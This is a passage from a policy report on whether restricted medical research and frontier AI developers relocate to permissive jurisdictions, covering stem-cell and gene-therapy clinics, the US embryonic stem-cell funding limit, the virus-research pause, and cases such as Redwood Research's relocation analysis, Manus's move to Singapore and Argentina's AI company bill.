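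But Americans often don't need to travel. In *Selling Stem Cells in the USA* (2016), Turner and Knoepfler found 351 businesses, with 570 clinics, that advertised stem-cell treatments directly to the public. When Turner repeated the search for *The American Stem Cell Sell in 2021*, he found 1,480 businesses with 2,754 clinics. The FDA considered many of these treatments unapproved drugs, but from late 2017 until May 2021 it gave most clinics time to comply. The United States thus permitted a large industry in practice, despite its strict rules.

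Stem-cell treatments also injured patients in the United States. *Vision Loss after Intravitreal Injection of Autologous "Stem Cells" for AMD* (Kuriyan, Albini and colleagues, 2017) describes three women who lost most or all of their sight after a Florida clinic injected cells from their own fat into both eyes. In 2019 a federal court stopped US Stem Cell, which press reports linked to that clinic, from selling a product made from patients' fat. Florida has since loosened its own rules with a 2025 law that lets doctors offer some stem-cell treatments for pain, wounds and orthopaedic problems without FDA approval, though the state law cannot repeal the federal rules.

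### Gene therapy in Próspera

Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, set up under a 2013 law that let such zones write many of their own regulations. A business there can adopt another country's rules or propose its own. Minicircle, a company from Austin, Texas, sold a gene therapy there for a reported $25,000. The therapy is an injection meant to make the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth, and the company markets the injection as a way to slow ageing.

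The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson publicised his own treatment in 2023. Some customers say they benefited, but the evidence comes mostly from the company and people who paid for the injection. Without a controlled trial, nobody can easily tell whether the therapy slows ageing or how often it causes harm.

Whether Honduras is a permissive country is debatable. Its congress repealed the law behind the zones in 2022, and its supreme court declared them unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera continued to operate, and its developer claimed nearly $11 billion from the Honduran state under a trade agreement with the United States. A small territory can thus keep permitting what the national government no longer wants to permit, and investment treaties can make it expensive for the government to end this.

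### What home regulators could still reach

In these cases, the knowledge was easy to take abroad. A spindle transfer needs a skilled embryologist and a well-equipped fertility laboratory, and many countries already have such laboratories. Patients could fly to them or send their eggs. But the providers usually kept some business ties to the country they had left. Zhang still had a clinic in New York and wanted American customers, so the FDA could object both to the work he had done in New York and to his advertising. It had no comparable power over Zukin, whose clinic and licence were in Kyiv.

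Enforcement was also weaker than the formal powers suggest. The FDA's letter did not end Zhang's work in Ukraine, where the joint company's registry entry still named him as a contact two years later. China imprisoned He Jiankui only after the children were born. The bans may have done more to limit the number of people treated. The mitochondrial clinics described here treated only dozens of people, although the cost and difficulty of the procedure must account for some of that.

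The hosts themselves also differed. Some had knowingly allowed the procedure, while others had never made a clear decision about it.

| Host and procedure | Law at the time | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Greece, spindle transfer | Lenient: the regulator approved a trial | The trial went ahead |
| Próspera, gene therapy | Lenient by design | Honduras repealed the zone law, but the zone continued |
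| Mexico, embryo transfer after spindle transfer | Unclear | Still no specific law by 2021 |
| Ukraine, pronuclear transfer | Unclear | A bill to authorise it failed in 2018 |
| China, pronuclear transfer | No specific ban | The ministry prohibited it in 2003 |
| Japan, stem-cell infusions | No specific law | Review became compulsory in 2014 |
| Russia, proposed embryo editing | Unclear | The ministry refused approval in 2019 |
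| China, embryo editing | Prohibited, but with weak penalties | It became a specific crime in 2020 |

Publicity often led host countries with unclear or weak rules to tighten them. In Mexico, after the 2016 birth, conservative politicians used Zhang's case to argue for a bill that would have prohibited genetically modified embryos and most embryo research. But *The need for regulation in the practice of human assisted reproduction*, a 2021 review, found that Mexico still had no specific law.

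A developer that depends on a gap in the law may therefore get to use it only once or twice. That is a serious problem for a fertility business, which needs a steady flow of patients, but much less of a problem for someone who needs permission only once, as a developer might for a single AI training run. Of the host countries that tightened their rules, only Russia did so before anyone had carried out the procedure there.

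## Did restricted research move abroad, and does the record carry over to AI?

A fertility specialist needs only a few staff and a partner clinic to work in a more permissive country. Research scientists have more to leave behind, including grants, equipment and colleagues, and so do AI developers. The best-measured case of restricted research is the American limit on funding for embryonic stem-cell research from 2001 to 2009.

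In 1998 a team in Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's cell types. Starting a new "line", a population of these cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory, meant destroying an embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing lines but not on new ones. Only 21 lines qualified, according to *International Stem Cell Collaboration*.

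This policy limited federal funding but did not ban the research. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out in *Growing Stem Cells* that scientists could still derive new lines with private, state or local money. The policy even opened federal funding for the first time, since the Clinton administration had invited applications but awarded no grants. Many scientists saw it as a restriction because they had expected more. Laboratories with federal grants had to keep their work on the newer lines physically separate. A ban like Louisiana's, which covered any destruction of embryos, would also have prohibited deriving new lines with private money.

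### Counting the papers

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, searched a citation database and found 1,392 articles published between November 1998 and the end of 2004. Only 132 reported research that used or derived human embryonic stem cells. After 2002, American output fell behind by more than chance would explain. Their comparison of the journals in which papers from 2002 to 2004 appeared included 32 American papers, 53 from other countries and 23 from international teams.

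Americans remained active in the field, though. Of the 50 organisations that published their first such paper in 2004, 21 were in the United States, and Owen-Smith and McCormick saw no difference between American and foreign rates of entry. American papers also appeared in more influential journals on average.

Other countries were catching up with the United States in science generally, so the policy may not have caused a gap in stem cell research. Furman and colleagues therefore compared stem cells with RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also emerged in the United States in 1998 and that the policy did not affect. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, then counted how many later papers by American and by foreign authors cited each set each year. If American citations fell behind foreign ones for stem cells but not for RNA interference,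 the policy was the likely reason.

By this measure, American stem-cell research was 59 percent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, but only 29 percent below from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically detectable. The 25 leading research universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Rich universities could replace federal money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support for it by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

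The timing casts a little doubt on the idea that the limit itself caused the fall. Bush announced the limit in August 2001, and research takes six months to a year to be published, yet the shortfall was already 51 percent that year. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged researchers, and they concede that it may also explain some of the later decline.

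Other ways of counting make the decline much smaller. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, used keywords to identify 993 papers from 1998 to 2008. The American share of these papers rose from 22 percent in 1998–2001 to 31 percent in 2006–2008, while the American share of RNA interference papers fell. Within stem cell research, the American share fell only in deriving new lines, the one activity the policy directly targeted. It dropped from 25 percent to 14 percent in 2002–2005, while China, South Korea and Britain gained. But only 94 of the papers concerned derivation, so a handful could have changed these percentages considerably.

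*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,847 papers published up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect on American research. It also grouped other countries by whether their laws or norms constrained the research, as in Germany, Italy and Japan, or left it fairly free, as in Britain, Israel and Singapore.

| Where the authors worked | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
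|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constraints | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The constrained countries' share was less than half their share in the two comparison fields, so legal and cultural constraints seem to have reduced research much more than the American funding limit did.

The table also helps explain why the studies disagree about the United States. For every 100 American papers on a topic, the flexible countries produced about 109 on RNA interference, 148 on other stem-cell research and 159 on embryonic stem cells. If RNA interference is the baseline, the United States fell behind the flexible countries in embryonic stem-cell research, but its share of the world total held up because the constrained countries lost so much. If other stem-cell research is the baseline, the United States hardly fell behind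 at all.

These shares can't distinguish research that moved from research that nobody did. If German laboratories had stopped work and everyone else had carried on as before, Britain's share would still have risen. But some evidence suggests that others filled the gap. Vakili and colleagues found that almost 30 percent of American embryonic stem-cell papers had foreign co-authors. American scientists worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them a real chance in the field. American states also stepped in, spending $250 million on the research in 2007.

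### Few scientists left

Roger Pedersen, the scientist everyone cited, left the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge in September 2001. He told Vaughan (2012) that he began seriously considering a move early that year, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, ended its review of his grant application. He decided to leave before Bush's announcement. His remaining stem-cell funding depended on one company's interest, and his laboratory had halted some work because nobody was sure whether even privately funded embryo research was allowed on campus.

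Britain offered Pedersen a professorship and, according to Progress Educational Trust, a grant of more than £1 million, but *A refreshing change of climate* (Manier, 2007) reports that he took a pay cut of about half. Britain later opened a £16.5 million stem-cell centre in Cambridge with Pedersen as director, and he expected to attract leading Americans, Hunter reported in *UK to open stem cell center*.

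Few researchers followed Pedersen abroad. A year after his move, Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002) reported "no stampede". By 2007 Pedersen was calling it more of a brain trickle than a brain drain, and he was competing for recruits with Harvard and the Californian universities. Other well-known departures are also weak evidence for a brain drain. Catherine Verfaillie, who led the University of Minnesota's stem-cell institute, left for personal reasons, according to American Medical News' *Stem cell researcher heads to Europe* (2005). Mahendra Rao resigned from a government laboratory over the funding limit, but Pallarito's *NIH stem cell chief resigns* reports that he went to Invitrogen, an American company.

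Stem-cell scientists had opportunities to move abroad. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) cites a survey by Aaron Levine of Princeton, in which heads of stem-cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as those in other biomedical fields to have received a job offer from abroad in the past year. These offers don't show how many scientists moved, however, and about a third of all the offers stem-cell scientists reported were from California, so those who wanted friendlier rules could often find them without leaving the country.

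Singapore tried to attract scientists too. It opened Biopolis, a large biomedical research campus, in 2003, and recruited Alan Colman, one of the scientists behind Dolly the cloned sheep. He came from Britain, where the law was already permissive, so Singapore's law can't have been the main attraction. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* finds that permissive rules helped predict which countries stem-cell scientists preferred. But China appealed mostly to American scientists of Chinese origin, which suggests personal ties also mattered. In the count by Vakili and colleagues, Singapore produced 4 percent of the world's embryonic stem-cell papers, compared with 1 percent of papers in each of the other two fields.

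The limit may also have led young researchers to choose less controversial subjects, which Pedersen described to Manier as an "invisible brain drain." A count of emigrants would not include these researchers. If Pedersen was right, part of the lost work did not move abroad.

### The pause on dangerous virus experiments

Unlike an embryonic stem-cell line, a virus can endanger people in other countries. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. Supporters said such experiments could help health agencies recognise dangerous strains early. Critics feared an accident could start a pandemic.

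In October 2014, after several safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. It asked researchers with other funding to pause such work voluntarily. Like the stem-cell limit, the pause applied to federal funding and did not make the experiments illegal.

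About twenty projects stopped at first, and the NIH later let roughly half of them resume. Some of these aimed to produce mice that could catch MERS, which researchers needed to test treatments. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review, and reviewers later approved bird-flu projects involving both Kawaoka and Fouchier.

American money had supported Fouchier's work, so the pause could affect research in the Netherlands that an ordinary American law might not have reached. The pause did not apply to laboratories with other funders. A Chinese team in Harbin had already combined H5N1 with a human flu virus and reported in 2013 that some of the hybrids spread through the air between guinea pigs. That work shows that capable laboratories existed elsewhere, but it came before the pause, so it isn't evidence that the pause moved research abroad.

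The most contentious claim is that the pause pushed coronavirus research to Wuhan. An American grant held by the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance did pay for experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during those years, including some that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. But the grant began in mid-2014, a few months before the pause, so the pause can't explain why the work was in Wuhan in the first place.

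People also disagree about whether the pause should have covered these experiments. The NIH decided in 2016 that the pause did not apply to them. Critics say they were the kind of experiment the pause was meant to stop, and in 2021 the NIH disclosed that mice infected with one of the combined viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original. If the critics are right, the United States was paying for work abroad that it had stopped funding at home. That would be a failure to enforce the pause, and it would not show that scientists had moved abroad. The origin of the virus that causes Covid-19 is a separate dispute.

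Nobody seems to have measured the effects of this pause as carefully as Furman and colleagues measured those of the stem-cell limit, so claims that it displaced a great deal of work, or none, are mostly guesses. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in China and other "countries of concern", but the order does not address research that other governments pay for.

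### Why the UN did not ban cloning

Governments once tried to settle a similar question by treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN convention against reproductive cloning, the creation of cloned babies. Agreement looked easy because almost no government defended the practice.

The United States, Costa Rica and other countries wanted the convention to ban cloned embryos for research as well. They thought a treaty that banned only cloned babies would implicitly approve of creating embryos to destroy them. Britain, Belgium, China and others refused to give up research they considered legitimate and medically promising, and each side preferred no treaty to the other's version.

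In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter, and a year later negotiators gave up on a binding text. In March 2005 the Assembly instead adopted a declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Governments could read that wording as either including or excluding research. Britain voted against the declaration and said that its stem-cell research would continue.

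More evidence about cloning would probably not have helped, because the two sides disagreed about the moral status of an embryo. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if governments agree that one practice is dangerous but refuse to ban it until they have settled a wider argument. The failure of the cloning treaty did less damage than it might have, since many countries banned reproductive cloning on their own and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. The technical difficulty and lack of demand probably helped as much as the laws.

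### Which precedents resemble AI?

A training run and an open-weight release differ too much for one precedent to fit both. The table compares them with three kinds of restricted medicine and research.

| Activity | Cost and visibility | Can the skill travel? | Do the effects stay with the participants? | Can others copy the result? | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility or gene treatment | Fairly cheap, easy to hide | Yes | Mostly | No, each patient needs a new procedure | Usually not |
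| Deriving a stem-cell line | Fairly cheap, easy to hide | Yes | Yes | Yes, by growing and shipping cells | Only before others receive the cells |
| Making a virus more dangerous | Needs a secure laboratory, but easy to hide | Yes, among specialists | Only if the virus stays contained | Yes, if the team publishes its method | Only before an escape or publication |
| Frontier training run | Extremely expensive, with a conspicuous data centre | Staff can move more easily than data centres | Only if the developer controls the model | Only if someone steals or publishes the parameters | Yes, if the developer has the only copies and the model has done no harm |
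| Open-weight release | Almost free after training, and public | Anyone with the file can do it | No | Yes | No |

Going to a clinic in Mexico, Ukraine or Próspera was more like travelling to use an AI service that is unavailable at home than like a training run or a release, because few people besides the patients and their children were at risk. Embryo editing is a partial exception because a child can pass the change on, but that takes a generation.

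The virus experiments are the closest match for a training run because only specialists can do them, an accident could harm people in other countries, and the team can still destroy what it has made if nothing has escaped. The main difference is cost. Many countries can afford a secure laboratory, so virologists have many more countries that could host their work than frontier developers do. A government can also detect a large data centre more easily than a laboratory experiment, although it can't tell from the building alone what kind of model is being trained there.

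The stem-cell limit is a weaker match, because the research did not endanger other countries and scientists could get around the limit by finding a donor, moving to California or leaving the forbidden step to a colleague in Britain. Frontier developers already rely mainly on private money, so an AI rule modelled on Bush's limit would barely affect them. The constrained countries are a better guide to what a prohibition might do. Their researchers published much less in the field, while researchers in permissive countries carried on. This fits the argument that the most permissive country decides, even though hardly anyone had to emigrate.

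The best comparison for an open-weight release is the publication of the bird-flu methods. In late 2011 an American advisory board asked Fouchier and Kawaoka to leave out important details, but it withdrew its objection to full publication a few months later. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. It granted the licence, and both papers appeared in 2012. The funding pause two years later could stop new experiments, but it could not make the published methods secret again.

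Stem-cell lines also spread from one place to many. Owen-Smith and McCormick found that 89 of the 132 papers they examined used at least one line from a single institute in Wisconsin. But laboratories had to sign an agreement with the institute to get those cells, so it knew who had them and could set conditions. People who download an open-weight model may have to accept a licence, but the developer often doesn't know who they are.

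## Could a frontier AI developer move to a more lenient country?

No frontier developer appears to have left its home country for lighter AI safety rules, but few governments have adopted rules strict enough to make leaving worthwhile. Better evidence on whether a developer would move comes from what a move would involve, what the home government could do to stop it, and what happened when an AI company moved for other reasons.

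A stem-cell scientist who moved from San Francisco to Cambridge had to find a job and rebuild a laboratory. A frontier AI developer would have to move six things abroad or replace them there.

| Part of the company | How easily it moves | What could hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Fairly easily, since this is mostly a legal change | Government control over investment and transactions |
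| Staff | One by one, easily, but hundreds at once would attract attention | Visas, family ties and, in China, bans on leaving the country |
| Chips | With great difficulty, since a large developer uses huge numbers of them | Export controls |
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | Very easily, since they are files | Export controls, if the government applies them to weights |
| Money | Quickly, but new investors may be hard to find | Asset freezes and sanctions |
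| Customers | They can stay where they are and buy from abroad | Market-access rules |

How much a company has to move depends on the rule it wants to escape. If the rule forbids training inside the territory, the company can rent computers abroad and leave its offices where they are. If the rule applies to every company with its headquarters there, the company may need a new legal home but could keep most of its engineers in the old one. Escaping the home government's control altogether is hardest, because that government can seize, freeze or switch off whatever the company leaves behind.

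### Could the US government stop a company from leaving?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation in California, argues that the president could block a frontier developer's departure under existing law, without asking Congress, and probably would. It considers a developer that wants to leave because of strict federal rules or political pressure, such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models.

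The US government could refuse to let a developer take its own advanced AI chips abroad. These chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, and taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company still owns it. Smuggling would be infeasible at this scale, since Redwood estimates that a frontier company would need to move millions of chips, while smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. Any shipping firm, bank or cloud provider that helped would also be breaking the law.

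This is probably the strongest step in the argument, but it matters less if the company is willing to wait. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a developer could abandon its old ones and install new ones abroad. Redwood responds that the US government could press chip manufacturers, which depend on American equipment and software, to stop supplying the company. Whether that would work depends on how tightly the United States controls the supply of chips, which a later section examines.

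The president's other main power comes from the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A company can hardly relocate without such transactions, since it has to rent offices, open bank accounts and sign contracts in its new country. Redwood thinks the president could use the act to stop a developer from moving its money, equipment and model weights, and people who defied the order could go to prison.

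This step is less certain. A company that leaves to avoid American rules is mainly a domestic problem, so the government would have to argue that frontier AI outside American control was a foreign threat. Redwood expects this to succeed because presidents and courts have read the act's threat requirement broadly. It also considers the recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs irrelevant, because tariffs are taxes and a ban on a transaction is not. But the act exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights also qualify, and it isn't clear that the argument would fail.

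Weights are also a weak point in the argument because Redwood's claim that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal seems to overstate current law. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. That May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The government could bring the requirement back, but a developer might already have sent its weights abroad by then.

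The files would be of limited use without enough chips to run them and train their successors. Redwood says that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of data centres to frontier developers, have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States, though it found no good estimates of where each developer's computing takes place. A company could move its head office to Europe and keep renting those American machines, but it would gain little independence because the US government could order the cloud provider to cut it off.

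American sanctions would make it difficult for the company even to pay salaries, because any bank that wants to do business in the United States would have to avoid the company. It would also lose its American investors, and Europe's venture capital market is only a fraction of the size of America's.

The government has the weakest hold on staff. Redwood accepts that individuals could leave with their own money, but doubts that their knowledge would be enough to compete. The French developer Mistral gives some support to that view. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in 2023, but its models still seem to fall short of the frontier. However, Mistral started with a small team and much less money than its American rivals, so it is only a rough guide to what a large, well-funded group of defectors could do.

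### Would the government want to stop it?

Redwood compares a frontier developer's departure to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects public alarm and a quick response from the president. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and the Biden administration also wanted to keep the technology at home. Redwood doubts that the government would treat a move to an ally much more gently. The United States has already pressured friendly countries over Iran sanctions, bank secrecy and chip exports to China.

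One objection is that the US government might tolerate a developer leaving, since it has allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell some of its chips to China and has supported new data centres in the Middle East. Redwood replies that chip sales earn money for American companies and that the government can stop them later. The government would get little in return for losing a frontier developer and could not easily force the company to come back.

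That reply is convincing for a sudden departure but less so for a gradual one. Suppose a developer builds its next three data centres abroad with American approval, opens a research office beside one of them, and hires most of its new staff there. The government might never face a decision that looked like letting the company go. Redwood expects a backlash against gradual moves too, and mentions a Biden-era rule that would have made companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States. But the Trump administration rescinded that rule, which suggests that the political will to stop a gradual move is weaker than Redwood's conclusion requires.

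A developer would also need a host country with money, electricity and enough independence to resist American pressure. Canada is close and friendly, but it depends heavily on trade with the United States. Saudi Arabia has money and wants data centres, but it needs American chips. The European Union is large enough to resist, but its own AI rules are strict, so a company seeking leniency would be unlikely to move there.

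If Redwood is broadly right, developers already in the United States can't easily move to a more permissive country. A strict American law would then be harder to escape than many people assume, and lobbyists' threats that a developer will leave would be less credible. But a president who opposed AI regulation could prevent a developer from leaving and still let it train whatever it liked. Redwood also points out that blocking a departure is much easier than nationalising a company, since a president generally can't seize private property without Congress.

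### What happened when Manus left China

The Chinese government has acted against an AI company that moved abroad, Manus. The company makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as web research and report writing. In July 2025 it announced that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore, according to Fortune (2026). It sharply reduced its staff in China, kept the core engineers and stopped offering its service there.

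Lighter AI safety rules don't seem to have been the main reason Manus moved from China to Singapore. The move gave it access to American venture capital and to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ekonomim's Turkish news report *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü*. Other Chinese firms have made the same move, which critics call "Singapore-washing". AFP's *How China block of AI deal could stop ‘Singapore-washing’* lists laxer regulation and foreign funding among the attractions. Manus was also much easier to move than a frontier developer, because it could build its product on other companies' models and didn't need to take a vast data centre with it.

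In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion. The law firm Withers described Manus as by then "on paper a Singaporean company", and Meta promised to wind down Manus's remaining business in China. The following month, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and outbound investment.

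In March 2026 officials called two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and then told them they couldn't leave China, although both worked from Singapore. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this to the *Financial Times*. On 27 April the government prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

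Meta gave up Manus after it had already begun to absorb the company's staff and technology. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reports that the founders still run the company and that it still serves users worldwide. Manus has since raised more than $500 million. UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped* names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as the lead investors, and says that Tencent and other existing shareholders put in more money. Manus had moved to Singapore partly to attract American investors, but it ended up relying largely on Chinese ones.

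The Chinese government's order cancelled the sale of Manus but not its move to Singapore. Asia Times argues that Chinese officials don't mind a company relocating its headquarters as long as its core technology, data and intellectual property stay in China. By its account, officials care about where the company trained its model and where its engineers gained their expertise, so moving to Singapore did little to make Manus foreign.

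New Chinese rules also cover the earlier stages of a move. According to Free Malaysia Today's *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026), they ban companies in sensitive sectors from transferring skilled staff abroad without approval. The Nation Thailand adds that the authorities can unwind a foreign transaction after it is completed. A Chinese developer that tried to copy Manus today could break the law by sending its engineers to Singapore, before it had found a foreign buyer.

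The case supports Redwood's view that a government can still control a company that has left on paper. But the Chinese government had a power that an American president mostly lacks. Fortune notes that China routinely bars people from leaving the country if they might face an investigation. It could do this to the founders because they had come back for a meeting. If they had stayed in Singapore, the government would have had less control over them, although Meta might have backed down anyway because it earns billions of dollars from Chinese advertisers.

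### Training abroad while selling at home

A company that wants to escape a single rule about training can run the training on computers abroad and leave everything else in place, which is easier than relocating. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a copyright case in the English High Court, shows how training abroad can fall outside a national law.

The picture agency Getty sued Stability AI in 2023, claiming that the company had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. British law lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission only for non-commercial research, so Getty might have had a strong claim if the training had taken place in Britain. But Getty had no evidence that the training happened there, and dropped the claim during the trial in June 2025. The court therefore never had to decide whether the training was lawful, even though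 Stability had its head office in London and offered its model to people in Britain.

Getty then relied on a British rule against importing or distributing an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the trained model was such an article. In November 2025 the judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an article, but held that this model was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim over images that carried versions of its watermark. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright question.

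A strict country might try to restrict a dangerous model in much the same way that UK copyright law restricts imports of infringing copies. If it can't regulate the training, it can ban the resulting model as a product. The High Court rejected the main part of Getty's case because of what counts as a copy under copyright law, so its reasoning would not prevent Parliament from banning a model for being dangerous. Parliament could also regulate British companies wherever they train, which the law applied in Getty's case did not do.

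Countries differ enough on copyright to give developers a reason to choose where they train. Japan has allowed companies to copy works for data analysis since 2019, even for commercial purposes, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore adopted a similar exception in 2021 for people with lawful access to the material. The EU allows commercial copying for this purpose unless the owner has opted out, and American courts decide case by case whether training is fair use.

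It is hard to tell how many training runs have moved because of these differences. The United States has most of the large data centres, so a British or European company may train there simply because the chips are available. Even a company that trains there because of copyright law may still have to follow the rules of its customers' countries. The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting European opt-outs, and according to its recitals, this applies wherever the model was trained.

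Companies choose sites for data centres partly because of the law. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is expanding its AI capacity in Malaysia to get around American export controls on advanced chips, according to Asia Times, and the Chinese government seems to accept this. There is no sign that ByteDance wants weaker safety rules, but its expansion shows that a developer can move part of its computing abroad without moving its headquarters or provoking its home government.

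Another partial move is for the parent company to stay at home while a foreign subsidiary trains the model under the host country's law. This might avoid a rule that covers only domestic companies, but a government can extend its rules to subsidiaries. American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, for example, bind foreign companies that Americans own or control. A subsidiary would also need chips, money and weights from its parent, which would give the home government opportunities to intervene.

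Partial moves, such as training a model abroad, are a bigger problem for strict countries than complete relocation, because a developer can keep its home market and most of its staff. Keeping the head office and profits at home may satisfy a government that is worried about losing its AI industry, but it doesn't help one that is worried about a dangerous model if the company trains that model in another country.

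### Argentina's invitation and who has accepted it

Some governments openly invite AI companies. In June 2026 the Argentine president, Javier Milei, promised in the *Financial Times* to keep AI "unregulated" and told technology companies, "We are open for business." Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026) reports that he wanted Buenos Aires to become for AI what Amsterdam was for seventeenth-century trade. He also proposed a new kind of company, the "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would run.

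The bill that followed is mostly about company law. It would replace a 1972 act and make it easier to set up and run businesses of all kinds. Its most unusual part would create the "automated company", which could carry on its ordinary business through AI agents, without employees. El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* reports that the original text made such a company liable for damage its AI systems cause, but only up to the value of its own assets. These provisions would matter to someone who wants to run a business with AI agents, but they offer little to a developer deciding where to train a frontier model.

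Accounts differ on how much human control the bill required. CNA reported on 3 July that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it. But researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original text would have allowed boards of directors made up of AI agents, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial*. Milei's own party was already retreating from the idea of a company without humans in charge. In August its leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, said the party would amend the bill to require identifiable people who answer for the company.

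Argentina's promise to keep AI unregulated may add less than it seems, because developers already have that freedom in most countries. The promise would matter mainly if other countries became stricter, and by then a different Argentine government might have withdrawn it. Honduras repealed the law behind Próspera less than ten years after adopting it. A developer planning a data centre worth billions of dollars would have to take the risk of a similar reversal seriously.

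In July, a representative of the president's press office told CNA that no companies or investment commitments were connected to the bill. OpenAI and Sur Energy had announced plans for an Argentine data centre in October 2025, with an investment of up to $25 billion, but that was months before Milei proposed the bill. The data centre would also host only some of OpenAI's computing, and the company would stay in the United States. A lawyer in Buenos Aires province reported more than a dozen inquiries about the new company form from entrepreneurs in Argentina and abroad, which suggests some demand, though apparently not from frontier developers.

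Lan Xuezhao, an investor in AI start-ups, told CNA that founders worry most about computing power, chips and energy. She thought light regulation could become more attractive as American and European rules tightened, but that Argentina's bill alone was unlikely to make the country an AI hub. She thought it mattered most whether talented people would go there. But Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thought a welcoming legal environment could give Argentina a "huge competitive advantage". They could both be right if the advantage goes to small companies that use AI rather than to those that train the largest models.

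By late September, the bill had spent about four months in the Senate without a date for debate, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). Meanwhile, the agency that registers companies had introduced some of the simpler changes by resolution, including fewer checks before registration and permission to contribute capital in cryptocurrency. The newspaper does not mention any provision for automated companies in the resolution. Milei then called Congress into an extraordinary session for December 2026. The companies bill is not among the session's eleven subjects, which are listed in El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026), so Congress is unlikely to pass it before 2027.

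Austria has also tried to attract American AI laboratories, but it can't make Milei's promise. The EU's AI Act applies there directly, and a developer that moved to Vienna would have more AI regulation to comply with than under American federal law. Austria might still appeal to a company that fears political pressure in Washington more than European regulators, but the powers that Redwood describes could be used to stop that move too.

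## Do governments weaken their own AI rules for fear of losing developers?

A frontier developer can easily threaten to move abroad, although moving would be slow, expensive and possibly illegal. If lawmakers believe the threat, or expect a rival country to overtake theirs, they may loosen, delay or drop a rule even if no developer leaves.

It is hard to tell how often this happens, because lawmakers change bills for many reasons. Companies lobby against costly rules whether or not they would ever leave, and governments postpone rules that they aren't ready to enforce. A case would be convincing if lawmakers cited the fear of losing developers or falling behind, the rules or their timetable changed after that fear arose, and no other explanation fit the change better. Lawmakers' stated reasons are the weakest of these three kinds of evidence, because a politician may cite China to defend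 a decision made for other reasons, and few would admit to giving in to a threat.

### OpenAI and the EU in 2023

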